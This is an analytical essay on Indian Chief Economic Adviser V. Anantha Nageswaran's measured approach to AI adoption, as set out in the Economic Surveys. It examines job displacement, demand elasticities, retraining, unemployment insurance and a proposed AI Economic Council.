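# V. Anantha Nageswaran's middle path on AI adoption and regulation in India

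## Who is Nageswaran, and why does he think India should neither rush AI nor refuse it?

V. Anantha Nageswaran is the Chief Economic Adviser to the Government of India, the finance ministry's senior economist. He oversees the ministry's Economic Survey, its yearly report on the economy. Since 2024, successive editions have developed a position on artificial intelligence for a country with more workers than good jobs. In this view, India should take a middle path between racing to automate and trying to keep the technology out. It should adopt AI at a measured pace and set up training and income protection before jobs disappear. It should avoid heavy regulation early on, but it should not remain passive.

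### The adviser and his Survey

The Indian government appointed Nageswaran Chief Economic Advisor on 28 January 2022, and he took charge the same day, according to Rediff's *V Anantha Nageswaran is India's new Chief Economic Advisor* (2022). His earlier posts included currency economist at Union Bank of Switzerland, head of research for Credit Suisse's private bank in Asia and global chief investment officer at Julius Baer. He has been dean of a business school, co-founded the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, and written a weekly newspaper column for fifteen years, according to the World Bank's *Dr. Nageswaran, Chief Economic Advisor to the Government of India*.

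According to the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey* page, the Survey reviews the past twelve months and sets out the economy's prospects, and the ministry presents it to both houses of Parliament during the budget session. The Chief Economic Adviser usually writes it with a team, though Business Standard's *What is Economic Survey* notes that another official's team drafted the 2021-22 edition because Nageswaran had only just arrived. The acknowledgements in the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2024-25* (2025) name nearly forty contributors from his office and the ministry's Economic Division. But Nageswaran signs the preface, where he writes, "I am responsible for the views expressed and the errors, if any". A chapter is therefore good evidence of what he will publish under his authority, but the preface is better evidence of what he thinks.

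The Survey's advice on AI does not bind the government. When the July 2024 Survey suggested attracting more Chinese investment, the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told reporters that the document was "not at all binding" on the government, according to Business Today's *'No rethinking to support Chinese investment'* (2024). He also told the lower house of Parliament that the Survey's views were not the government's, the Eastern Mirror (2024) reported.

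### What the July 2024 Survey had already argued

In his preface to the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2023-24* (2024), Nageswaran wrote that AI cast "a huge pall of uncertainty" over workers at every skill level, and that such a capital- and energy-intensive technology was "probably one of the last things" a growing, lower-middle-income economy needed. He did not propose to stop it, but he asked companies, whose pre-tax profits had nearly quadrupled in three years, to think harder about using AI to make workers more productive (augmentation) rather than to do their tasks for them (displacement).

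The *Employment and Skill Development* chapter of the Economic Survey 2023-24 cited International Monetary Fund research that put 26 per cent of Indian employment in occupations highly exposed to AI. That included 14 per cent where AI is likely to complement the worker and 12 per cent where it is less likely to. The chapter also cited a forecast from the consultancy Capital Economics that employment in business process outsourcing (call centres and back-office work for other companies) would fall considerably within ten years.

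A box on English weavers, which follows work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, is more revealing. The spinning jenny made yarn cheap, which raised demand for handloom weavers. Then the power loom replaced them, and their real wages halved between 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that a machine's effect on workers depends on how owners use it and how much power workers have. Much of the later Survey's reasoning follows from that conclusion.

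### The case against rushing

*Labour in the AI Era*, a chapter of the Economic Survey 2024-25 published on 31 January 2025, gives the fuller statement. It starts from India's need for an average of about 78.5 lakh (7.85 million) new non-farm jobs a year until 2030. The ministry's economists calculated that figure for the Economic Survey 2023-24 from population projections, without estimating AI's effects. They assumed that the share of men in work would stay constant, the share of women in work would rise by one percentage point a year, and agriculture's share of the workforce would fall from 45.8 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent by 2047. If women enter work more slowly or more workers stay in farming, the target shrinks. Still, it shows why a country with surplus labour would treat displacement differently from an ageing one. Every ten lakh (one million) jobs that AI removed would add about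 13 per cent to a year's target, which India already struggles to meet.

The jobs at risk are also ones India has relied on. A significant share of its information technology workforce does low-value-added work, which firms can most easily automate to cut costs. The chapter cites a press report that PhonePe, an Indian payments company, had cut 60 per cent of its support staff while transactions multiplied. But the direct job losses would fall on a fairly small group, since more than 45 per cent of Indian workers were in agriculture in 2022-23 and under 30 per cent in services.

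Job losses from AI could also hurt the wider economy, because India's growth depends on household consumption. A company that replaces its support staff saves on wages, but the shops and landlords those workers paid lose income. No single firm has a reason to account for that loss, so firms acting sensibly on their own could automate faster than is good for the economy as a whole. The chapter gives no estimate of this effect, and cheaper services would offset some of it by leaving other customers with more to spend.

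The chapter also draws on history, citing Andrew Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England. Past technological revolutions displaced large numbers of people, many of whom took decades to find other livelihoods. In early industrial Britain, wages trailed well behind productivity during a period historians call Engels' pause. The chapter acknowledges that the share of people in work rose over the twentieth century despite new machinery. Its worry is how long the transition lasts and who bears the burden, because India cannot withstand "protracted labour displacement".

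Even if all this is right, the danger could still be remote, and the chapter concedes that forecasts of job losses "may be well above what might actually materialise". Its argument rests on a rule for acting under uncertainty. An outcome with tremendous consequences deserves serious attention "no matter how low the probability is", and a policymaker should prefer preparing too much to preparing too little.

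Taken literally, that rule would justify almost any expense against almost any disaster. It could also justify faster adoption, since moving slowly might do India serious harm if its export business went to countries that adopted AI sooner. A narrower version holds up better. Better schools, retraining and a safety net are worth having even if AI displaces hardly anyone, so overpreparing does little harm. Slowing adoption, however, gives up productivity every year it lasts. The precautionary argument therefore supports preparing for AI more strongly than it supports adopting it at a measured pace.

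Nageswaran's preface to the 2024-25 Survey is less enthusiastic about AI than the chapter it introduces. He calls the chapter "a brave attempt" that tentatively suggests some of the fears about AI might be misplaced. He then adds that AI may suit societies with a shrinking workforce, but policymakers in a labour-rich country have to ask whether they need it at all, and should examine its costs and benefits more closely if the answer is unclear.

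### The case against keeping AI out

Even so, neither the preface nor the chapter proposes refusing AI. The Free Press Journal's *India At Economic Inflection Point, Needs New Growth Strategy For AI Era* reported that Nageswaran was urging India in September 2026 to use AI to raise labour productivity. The chapter's evidence against refusing AI comes largely from workplaces where people and machines worked together. Robots had replaced only about 10 in every 10,000 Indian manufacturing jobs by 2016. Banks still employed tellers after cash machines arrived, because tellers moved from clerical work to sales and advice.

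The most relevant result comes from *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It found that an AI assistant raised customer support agents' productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among new and lower-skilled agents. The second figure is the more attractive one for India because it suggests that AI can bring half-trained workers closer to the standard of experienced ones.

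But higher productivity can also mean fewer jobs. If each agent in a call centre handles 14 per cent more calls, the centre can deal with the same number of calls using 12 per cent fewer agents. The July 2024 Survey had also expected customer support work to shrink. Whether workers assisted by AI keep their jobs depends on whether cheaper service brings in more business, a question on which the chapter cites James Bessen, an economist at Boston University.

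Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. In each industry, employment rose alongside automation for a long time before it fell. Bessen explains this pattern by demand. When cloth was expensive, most people owned little of it, so lower prices increased sales enough that mills needed more workers even though each yard took less labour. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further price cuts added few sales, and productivity gains began to eliminate jobs. The chapter shortens this record somewhat, describing data "since the 1930s", but it is right that automation adds jobs where demand is unsatisfied and removes them where demand is largely met. Bessen also expects workers to face disruptive moves into new industries that require new skills, which fits both the Survey's caution and its hope.

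### What the elasticities imply for jobs

To find out which Indian services still have unsatisfied demand, the ministry's economists estimated demand elasticities: the percentage by which demand for a service rises when its price falls by one per cent. They applied Bessen's model to the Reserve Bank of India's industry database for 1994 to 2023. The equation relates demand per head, D, to wages, w, and the service's price, p:

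ln D = α + β₁ ln(w/p) + β₂ (ln(w/p))² + γ₁ ln w + γ₂ (ln w)² + ε

The elasticity is the rate at which ln D changes with ln(w/p), which rises as the service becomes cheaper relative to wages. The ratio w/p equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of the sector's income. If that share stays constant, a one per cent rise in output per worker raises demand by a percentage equal to the elasticity.

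When companies pass productivity gains on in lower prices, employment rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 10 per cent, companies pass on the whole gain, and labour's share of income does not change. In finance, with an elasticity of 1.86, customers buy about 19 per cent more. Since each worker produces 10 per cent more, the sector needs a little over 8 per cent more workers. In post and telecom, with an elasticity of 0.32, customers buy only 3 per cent more, and employment falls by about 6 per cent. The chapter gives only the elasticities; the job figures here are an illustration calculated from them, not a forecast by the ministry.

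| Sector | Survey's demand elasticity | Illustrative change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.86 | +8.5% |
| Health and social work | 1.3 | +2.9% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 1.2 | +1.9% |
| Business services | 1.08 | +0.8% |
| Education | 0.77 | −2.2% |
| Post and telecom | 0.32 | −6.3% |

The business services row matters most for the AI debate because it contains the information technology and outsourcing firms. Its elasticity is barely above one. The chapter gives no margin of error for any of the six figures, and a small error in this one would turn the gain into a loss. The category is also very wide, combining call centres with the research and engineering offices that multinationals run in India. According to the chapter, employment could fall in call centres while the average looks healthy.

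Foreign demand is another difficulty. The model estimates how much of a service people buy per head as it gets cheaper, but Indian technology firms sell much of their work to companies abroad. An American bank that used to pay for a support desk in Bengaluru may now compare the desk's price with that of software running in its own offices. India's past demand for business services is of little use in predicting that choice.

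The estimates also mostly describe older technology, such as computers, mobile phones and the internet. Those tools took over some tasks and left people with the rest, so more business still meant more staff. An AI system that did the whole job could meet the extra demand by itself, and higher sales would no longer lead to more jobs. Elasticities also change as prices fall. *Automation and jobs*, Bessen's own summary on VoxEU, explains that demand is elastic while prices are high and becomes inelastic as they drop. The squared terms in the equation allow for this change, but the chapter reports a single number for each sector. The figure of 1.86 for finance describes a country where many people still lacked basic banking, and a steep fall in prices could use up that unmet demand.

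The assumption that firms will pass productivity gains on to customers through lower prices may be the most fragile. According to the chapter, this is doubtful in telecom, where a few large operators could keep the saving as profit. Employment in other sectors also depends on it. If financial firms passed on only half of their gain, employment in finance would fall by just under 1 per cent instead of rising by 8.5 per cent. Finance would have to pass on a little over half of its gain before it added any jobs, and business services would have to pass on about 93 per cent.

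## What should be in place before jobs are lost, and who should pay?

Even if employment in business services held up, a multinational's research office would probably not hire a call-centre agent who had lost her job. She would need new skills, and money to live on while she learned them. The Economic Survey 2024-25 argues that India should build the institutions to provide both before large numbers of people need them.

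### Britain's institutions, and how late they came

In his Oxford speech *Ideas and Institutions*, Haldane (2018) asked why British living standards took off around 1750 after centuries of near-stagnation. Inventions alone could not explain this, because the economy had grown in bursts long before. From 1300 to 1700 it expanded slightly more than half the time, by an average of 5.3 per cent a year, but slumps averaging 5.4 per cent a year wiped out the gains. After 1700, it was in recession only 30 per cent of the time. Haldane credits institutions with much of the change, because they helped people through upheavals that might once have become long slumps.

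The Survey adopts Haldane's two categories. Enabling institutions teach and retrain workers and help them move to new jobs. His examples are universities and compulsory schooling, which Britain introduced for children aged five to ten in 1880. Insuring institutions protect workers' income and welfare during the transition. The Survey repeats several of his examples, including credit unions and the Young Men's Christian Association, which began in 1844 by helping young men who had left their villages for factory work. It also names the National Insurance Act of 1911 and the Beveridge Report of 1942. Trade unions had run an early form of unemployment insurance, and these two measures made it a state responsibility and then extended it. The Survey adds a third category, stewarding institutions, which watch a new technology and set rules for its use.

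James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in 1764, but Britain did not introduce national insurance until 147 years later. In Haldane's account, people generally built these institutions in response to hardship, so Britain's history is not a model for preparing in advance. The Survey's case for preparing earlier is that institutions take years to build, they need money and expertise, and few people see the point of them until the damage has begun.

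*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), offers some evidence for acting early. It simulates a developing economy hit by a wave of automation. In one version the government responded generously within two and a half years, while in the other it spent less and retraining did not start until the fifth year. The first economy suffered less and enjoyed the productivity gains sooner. But its government was both quicker and more generous, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of speed.

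### Which skills, and for whom?

The ministry's economists advise against building training around particular AI tools, because skills with those tools could be obsolete very soon. They prefer foundational skills, which are useful in many jobs and make it easier to learn the next tool. A year later, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the AI chapter of the 2025-26 Economic Survey, extended this advice to primary schools, recommending that they concentrate on literacy, numeracy, reasoning and communication.

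This is sensible advice for a six-year-old but much less useful to a 35-year-old support agent, who may gain more from a narrow course that leads to an actual vacancy. For workers changing jobs, Brollo and colleagues see a larger role for apprenticeships and sector-specific training. The two AI chapters cover schools and colleges in far more detail than they cover mid-career adults, though those adults could be among the first to need help.

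The most developed proposal in the 2025-26 Survey is "earn-and-learn". From class 11, when they are about 16, students would take paid apprenticeships and project placements that count towards their degrees. Companies and colleges would design the placements together, with public seed funding and incentives for employers. India already has some of the systems this requires, including a national system for storing academic credits and rules that let students leave a degree and return to it. The economists argue that if AI outperforms educated beginners, students can no longer wait until after university to gain experience.

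But the scheme depends on employers having junior work to offer, and they may not. Nageswaran himself told a management education conference on 18 September 2026 that AI now did exactly this work and that "the bottom rungs of the ladder are being sawn off", according to IANS's *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work* (2026). A company that takes on an apprentice under those conditions pays for training and gets little useful work in return. The public incentive would have to cover the difference, which the Survey does not estimate.

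He advised business schools that adding one AI elective "will not be enough". He said they should teach judgement through case studies and decision-making exercises, so that managers know what to ask an AI system and when to trust its answer. He conceded that the parts of management AI cannot do are also the hardest to teach in a classroom. Case studies may therefore replace only part of what people used to learn in their first jobs.

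Another option is to steer people toward work outside offices. The 2025-26 Economic Survey calls for a national map of skilled jobs that employers struggle to fill. It lists nursing and elderly care as already understaffed, and physiotherapy, advanced metalwork, electrical work, cooking and early childhood education as fields with long apprenticeships. In a June 2026 interview with the news agency ANI, Nageswaran said that the era of software and MBA dominance was over and that India had made welding, plumbing and carpentry "unacceptable, unrespectable, and unfashionable", according to the Free Press Journal's *CEA Nageswaran Calls For Shift From White-Collar Jobs To Trade Skills*. Haldane had similarly suggested in 2018 that the long rise in demand for thinking skills, relative to manual and social ones, might reverse.

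Nageswaran went further and said that AI would not affect caregiving, cooking, hospital support and similar work. That claim is too strong even if machines never do these jobs, because households that lose an office salary hire fewer cooks and carers, and former office workers who retrain as electricians compete with existing electricians. The mapping exercise is still a proposal, so nobody yet knows how many vacancies exist. It is also hard to say whether the trades could absorb a large share of the people who will need non-farm jobs, or what those trades would pay.

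In July 2026 he spoke at a Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) summit about global capability centres, the Indian offices where multinationals do in-house work such as accounting, software and research. He said a centre whose value rested only on doing simple tasks cheaply was "under real threat", Outlook Business reported. He expected centres that moved to harder work to thrive, with AI raising the value of each person in them. He suggested that the government could support this shift but not carry it out, saying it "can build the runway, but it cannot fly the plane", according to Deccan Chronicle's *CEA Urges Industry To Invest In Skilling, Innovation To Counter AI Challenges*.

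The runway consisted largely of tax rules that give the centres more certainty and a framework to encourage them to open in smaller cities. Those measures may bring in investment, but they do not retrain workers. Nageswaran left retraining mainly to companies, in closer collaboration with colleges and the government, while acknowledging that too few Indian graduates arrive ready for work.

### What a worker who loses a job can claim

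Retraining also takes time, and most people cannot afford to spend months without pay. The 2024-25 AI chapter calls for safety nets to protect existing workers, and the 2025-26 AI chapter lists "limited safety nets" among the facts that AI policy must take into account. But neither specifies a scheme, a level of benefit or a cost.

India has no general unemployment benefit, so what a worker can claim depends on the job she has lost. Under the Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, an employer who retrenches a worker with at least a year's service owes her 15 days' pay for each completed year. The employer must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to her. These rules don't cover managers. At the start of 2026, the Employees' State Insurance scheme covered people earning up to ₹21,000 a month. It offered insured workers who lost their jobs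 half their average daily earnings for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime.

For a covered worker with four years' service, that comes to about four months' pay, on top of any savings in her provident fund. A software tester on ₹50,000 a month would get the severance and the reskilling money but not the insurance. An informal worker, with no contract and no contributions, can usually claim none of it. Rural households have a legal guarantee of manual work, which a December 2025 law raised from 100 to 125 days a year, but that is little use to someone who has lost a job in a city.

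The chapters could have included a cost estimate for something better. Suppose the government paid half of a ₹20,000 monthly wage for six months to ten lakh displaced workers. This would cost ₹60 billion, roughly 0.1 per cent of the central government's yearly spending. This is only an illustration and leaves out administration and retraining, but it suggests that India could afford to insure formal workers against a moderate shock. Informal workers are harder to reach because they often have no wage record to prove what they earned or that their job has ended.

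American evidence gives a reason to try generous unemployment insurance. Brollo and colleagues compared areas of the United States where industrial robots spread between 2000 and 2007. Wages fell by about two-thirds less in states with generous insurance than in the others, although employment fell by similar amounts. The likely explanation is that people with some income could hold out for a job that suited their skills. Insurance therefore played part of the role that the Survey assigns to enabling institutions. The economists expect the benefit to workers to be larger in poorer countries, where people have fewer savings, but those countries also have less money and weaker administration.

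In their simulations, a benefit that became more generous only while unemployment was unusually high did better than a permanent increase, which discouraged people from looking for work. The model represents an advanced economy, and India would first need a basic benefit that it could raise.

Income support has limits too. The 2024-25 Survey quotes Eric Posner, an American law professor, who doubts that any safety net could protect people from the psychological effects of mass, permanent unemployment. If he is right, preventing some job losses matters as much as compensating workers for them. The Survey looks to companies to limit the losses.

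### The warning to companies

The 2024-25 chapter asks firms to show "a high degree of social responsibility" by introducing AI more gradually and with some sensitivity. Otherwise, it predicts, demands for intervention and for public money to compensate workers will become "irresistible". The state would then have to fund this by taxing firms' profits from replacing labour, which would hurt India's growth potential and leave everyone worse off.

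This warning presents the tax as an outcome to avoid. It also overstates the harm, since an agent who lost her job and received compensation would be better off than one who received nothing.

The chapter supports the tax with a weak citation to *Gen-AI*, an IMF paper by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024). The paper's summary and conclusions recommend safety nets and retraining, and note that fiscal policy will help determine who gains from AI, but they do not propose taxing profits from replacing labour. *Gen-AI* does show why someone might want such a tax. In its simulations, based on Britain, capital income rises in every scenario and goes disproportionately to the well-off, while the effect on wages depends on how well AI complements workers.

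In June 2024, seven months before the Survey appeared, Brollo and colleagues at the IMF advised against special taxes on AI because such taxes are hard to operate and hold back productivity. A tax office would have to work out how many people a company would have employed without AI. A firm that dismissed 600 of its 1,000 agents would owe the tax, while a new rival that opened with 400 agents and the same software could say it had replaced nobody.

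Brollo and colleagues prefer stronger general taxes on income from capital. The IMF also suggested that governments consider taxing excess profits, according to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*. Neither tax requires anyone to count replaced workers. India could therefore pay for compensation without the tax the Survey warns about, although a general tax would not give individual firms a reason to automate more slowly.

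### Why would a firm hold back?

Nageswaran made the appeal to business leaders himself at the CII's annual summit in May 2025. He accepted that competition would require more AI, but reminded them that India had to create at least eight million livelihoods a year outside agriculture. Support for labour-intensive manufacturing had to come from "policies in the private sector" as well as from government, according to Outlook Business' *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions* (2025). He offered something like a bargain, in which the government would trust and deregulate business, and business would provide investment, jobs and pay in return.

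A firm that keeps its side of the bargain may lose customers to one that does not. If two outsourcing companies bid for the same contract and one automates quickly and cuts its price, the other loses the work, and its employees lose their jobs anyway. Dabla-Norris, who helped lead the IMF's fiscal study, says in a set of slides that firms do not take into account the frictions in labour and credit markets that make adjustment costly. The 2025-26 Survey also notes that firms intent on cutting costs are more inclined to scale up AI rapidly.

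The threatened tax would also do little to restrain companies. If a company saves ₹100 million a year by replacing staff and the state later takes 30 per cent of the gain, the company still keeps ₹70 million a year, plus everything it saved before the tax began. Each company also has more reason to worry about losing a contract this year than about a tax that may come later.

The best reply is that replacing workers quickly is often bad business. A company that dismisses its junior staff may have nobody to promote in ten years, while one that uses AI to take on more difficult work can grow without dismissing anyone. Nageswaran relied on this argument, which requires no sacrifice from companies, in his July speech on capability centres. It is convincing for firms that can move into harder work, but much less so for a call centre whose clients want the same service for less money.

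Those firms could show restraint only under an agreement that also covers their competitors. The 2024-25 Survey proposes a "tripartite compact" between government, the private sector and academia to raise the quality of the workforce and spread the gains from AI widely. The Survey does not specify the parties' obligations or a penalty for companies that ignore them. The AI Economic Council, proposed a year later, would at least bring firms together to plan deployment.

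The compact also leaves out workers. In labour policy, "tripartite" normally means government, employers and unions, but here universities take the unions' place. The omission is strange because the Survey draws on Haldane, who describes unions insuring their members decades before the state did. Workers' representatives would also have the strongest reason to notice when a company broke its promises.

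India could give the compact some force by funding unemployment insurance from employers' contributions and charging more to companies that dismiss more people, as American states already do. The government would not need to decide whether AI had caused a dismissal, firms would face the cost while still deciding whether to dismiss workers, and the money would go to the workers affected. But employers might respond by hiring more cautiously or using more informal labour, which would harm India. The charge also would not apply to a software company in California competing with an Indian firm to sell the same service to an American bank.

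## How fast should AI be adopted, and is there still time to prepare?

Retraining schemes, unemployment insurance and a compact with employers all take years to set up. In the Economic Survey 2024-25, the ministry's economists gave two reasons to think India had enough time. First, AI was so new that rich and poor countries were equally placed to work out its uses. Second, earlier technologies had spread slowly, because people adopted them widely only once they were practical, reliable, supported by infrastructure and efficient in their use of resources.

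A year later, the economists had largely abandoned the first reason. They wrote in the 2025-26 Economic Survey that a few firms still controlled the most advanced AI, and that high-income countries accounted for 58.4 per cent of AI use in April 2025. The second reason has held up better, though parts of it have not.

### Four conditions for mass adoption

On practicality, the economists wrote in January 2025 that language models could ace exams but the field was "still far from" original, publishable research. That judgement was out of date in less than two years, as AI has since proved major open theorems in mathematics. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and this work is much closer than mathematics to what Indian technology companies sell.

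The economists, however, used "practicality" to mean low cost, ease of use and measurable benefits at work. They doubted that chatbots had proved practical in customer service, because customers preferred to take complex questions to a human. But the same chapter reported that PhonePe had cut its support staff by 60 per cent. Most questions to a payments company are probably simple, and a chatbot that handles only those can still replace many people.

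The economists argued that AI made too many mistakes to work without human oversight, which would limit job losses. A task needs less oversight when its mistakes are easier to catch. An AI system can make any number of false starts on a mathematical proof if a computer checks the final version, and thorough automatic tests do a similar job for software. Legal advice can't be checked this way. Indian employers do seem to be paying for oversight. According to Prokerala's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026), the job site foundit found that employers were increasingly recruiting graduates to operate and validate AI systems. But AI-led roles made up only 4 per cent of entry-level hiring, and if one person can check the work that five beginners used to do, oversight saves one job in five.

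Infrastructure may delay AI less than it delayed earlier technologies. Factories needed canals and household appliances needed a power grid, but a call centre can use a model running in another country over its existing internet connection. More than a billion Indians had some form of broadband at the end of 2025. The work inside a company, such as cleaning up its records, redesigning jobs and training managers, takes longer. The economists counted this work as infrastructure too, and their case for a slow spread is strong on this point.

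They worried that AI needed enormous amounts of money, electricity and water, and noted that training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI $78.4 million. But a business that uses a model does not pay that cost directly. It compares the price of the service with the wages it would save, and investors can keep that price down for years by accepting losses. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) finds that AI investment is running far ahead of revenue.

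None of this shows how widely Indian firms use AI. The Economic Survey 2025-26 cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 organisations worldwide, in which 88 per cent used AI somewhere but only 7 per cent of those had fully deployed it. The better-known figures for India count individual users. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, noted that India had more ChatGPT users than any country except the United States. Personal use, such as a student's homework, doesn't show that firms have reorganised their work around AI. If Indian firms are slow to reorganise, most Indian workers may still have several years to prepare.

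Slow adoption in India would not protect everyone. An outsourcing worker can lose her job because a client in Chicago has adopted AI, even if her own employer has not. Employers can also act before the technology is ready. A company that expects AI to do its junior work in two years can stop recruiting juniors now. The Economic Survey 2024-25 noted that labour markets were already shifting "in anticipation of a distant future".

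### Early signs from the United States

The Economic Survey 2025-26 looked for early warnings in American professional, business and information services, where offices are among the most exposed to AI. It modelled the employment of non-supervisory workers from March 2016 to July 2025, taking account of output, wages, prices and interest rates. The model allowed the link between output and employment to change after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. Employment responded less to output growth after that date than before. The Survey found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector.

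The economists call this a structural shift but do not claim that AI caused it. They are right to be cautious, because a technology hiring boom ended at about the same time, which could produce a similar pattern.

They are less careful with another result. Their model also gives the post-2022 period a positive coefficient, which they take as a sign that firms may have added staff to install the new systems. But in the long-run equation, the total effect of the period combines two terms:

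9.409 − 0.938 × output

The two coefficients have to be interpreted together. If output is measured as the natural logarithm of real GDP in billions of dollars, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the two terms cancel out at a GDP of about $22.7 trillion. Above that level, which US real GDP passed in 2023, the total effect on employment is negative.

The economists took some comfort from a study of American payroll records, which they said had found only a "minor" difference in job prospects between occupations highly exposed to AI and those less exposed. But the main finding of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), was that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others, even after controlling for shocks to individual firms.

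The gap has since grown. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data up to June 2026. From November 2022 to that month, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier.

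"Minor" fairly describes the figures for all ages. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, against 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But India needs millions of new jobs a year for its growing workforce, so it has most reason to look at the youngest workers.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In October 2026, Yale's Budget Lab, whose earlier study the Indian economists also cited, still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Both findings can be right, because employers can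 turn away many beginners without noticeably changing total national employment.

The American gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign of more people leaving their jobs. The protections India has or might build, severance pay and unemployment insurance, go to people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never found one would get neither.

### What Nageswaran said in 2026

On 16 February, Nageswaran told the India AI Impact Summit that India could become the first large society in which abundant labour and machine intelligence strengthened each other. "This will not happen by drift," he said, as Ambey (2026) reported in *CEA bats for urgent, holistic reforms to integrate AI, employment*. He said the window was still open but "not indefinite".

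Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Requires Commitment, Won't 'Just Happen By Drift'* (2026) presented Nageswaran's speech as a call to adopt AI urgently, but the fuller quotations suggest he was asking India to prepare faster, which is compatible with adopting AI at a measured pace. He wanted technology and employment to advance together, and his first step was to reform education.

In June he sounded less alarmed. He told the news agency ANI that AI valuations were a bubble and that companies seeking capital had frightened workers to impress investors, Asianet Newsable reported. He said there was "far too much fear" and too little information, and that a serious conversation about AI and jobs could happen "only after the current bubble is behind us". He added that the price of AI services might slow their spread and give people more time. But he also said that people were losing their jobs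 and that he did not want to trivialise it. In the same interview he said AI could be more disruptive than earlier technologies because it affected both cognitive and skill-based work, according to The Tribune's *AI can be more disruptive*.

A fall in share prices would show less about how long India has to prepare than he implied. Goswami's paper, published by the Takshashila Institution, which Nageswaran co-founded, describes AI as a "productive bubble", in which heavy early investment is not necessarily irrational or disastrous. The 2024-25 economists had drawn on a similar idea from Carlota Perez, a historian of technology, that investors build infrastructure during a boom and the economy uses it for decades. India would have more time if the surviving AI companies raised their prices after a crash, but less if new owners bought data centres cheaply and charged less.

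By September, Nageswaran was describing the loss of junior work as already under way. He asked in a speech where the next generation would learn judgement if AI took away the work that had always taught it, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'*. He expected the problem to last 20 to 30 years. In October, he listed five risks from excessive optimism about AI, including data-centre debt and risks to jobs and public finances, the Hindi news outlet Amar Ujala (2026) reported.

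Most of these statements are consistent. AI can eliminate many entry-level jobs without causing mass unemployment, and American payrolls show roughly that pattern. But the June interview conflicts with the others on timing. India cannot act now, as he urged in February, and also wait for a bubble to burst before it seriously discusses jobs. Waiting would also contradict the 2024-25 Survey's advice to prepare while the size of the danger is still unknown.

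### Are Indian firms still hiring beginners?

The news from Indian employers in autumn 2026 was closer to his September warning. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that India's biggest technology companies were hiring far fewer fresh graduates and that industry experts expected a shortage of experienced workers later. On 5 December, Narayana Murthy, co-founder of the technology company Infosys, said mass hiring of graduates was unlikely for now, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

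The most detailed figures come from foundit's August report. Hiring of "freshers", as Indian employers call new graduates, fell 10 per cent from a year earlier, while hiring of people with seven to ten years' experience rose 11 per cent. The technology industry's share of fresher hiring had fallen from 32 to 24 per cent.

The report claims that one in four entry-level IT jobs disappeared in a year, but that figure matches the fall in the industry's share of fresher hiring, not a count of jobs. Since total fresher hiring also fell, the figures imply that technology companies hired about a third fewer freshers. Some of that work moved to other employers, though. Hiring for technology occupations rose by 10 per cent across all industries, partly because banks, manufacturers and multinationals' capability centres were creating such roles themselves.

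AI is also only one possible cause of the cuts to entry-level jobs. Companies made them partly because they had overhired after the pandemic, according to The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026). Weak business could explain some of the rest. Crisil, a ratings agency, expected the IT sector's revenue and headcount to grow slowly this fiscal year and next, Sangeetha (2026) reported in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*. Demand is rising for experienced staff and falling for beginners, which is consistent with AI doing junior work but could also result from companies correcting an earlier excess of juniors.

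Nobody has yet separated these causes for India. According to Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026), researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras called in October for studies of which tasks in India AI can take over. Until such studies exist, the hiring figures are a reason to prepare quickly but a weaker basis for deciding which uses of AI to slow down.

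### A council to set the pace

The Economic Survey 2025-26 nevertheless proposes a public body, the AI Economic Council, to influence that choice. Setting the pace of adoption would be among its most urgent duties. The Survey argues that adopting AI too quickly could displace workers faster than the economy finds them new jobs, while delay could trap firms in low productivity.

The council would follow five principles. AI should serve human welfare, so anyone proposing a major deployment would have to show credibly how it would produce a net social and economic benefit. Policy should reflect India's labour market by assessing the effect on workers in advance and planning for those who lose out. Adoption should proceed in phases, as institutions and skills become ready. Policy should give skills the same priority as technology. And the council should set firm rules against abuses such as discriminatory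 algorithms and intrusive monitoring of workers.

To phase in adoption, the council might sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", based on how ready the data, skills, laws and support for displaced workers are. It would also work with companies on a ten-year roadmap showing which jobs AI would automate or augment, how many and where. Companies may not want to reveal which jobs they plan to cut, and ten years is a long time to forecast a technology that outpaced the economists' 2024-25 expectations within two years. The economists also suggest that companies register AI products and report on their use, which would at least show how fast adoption was happening.

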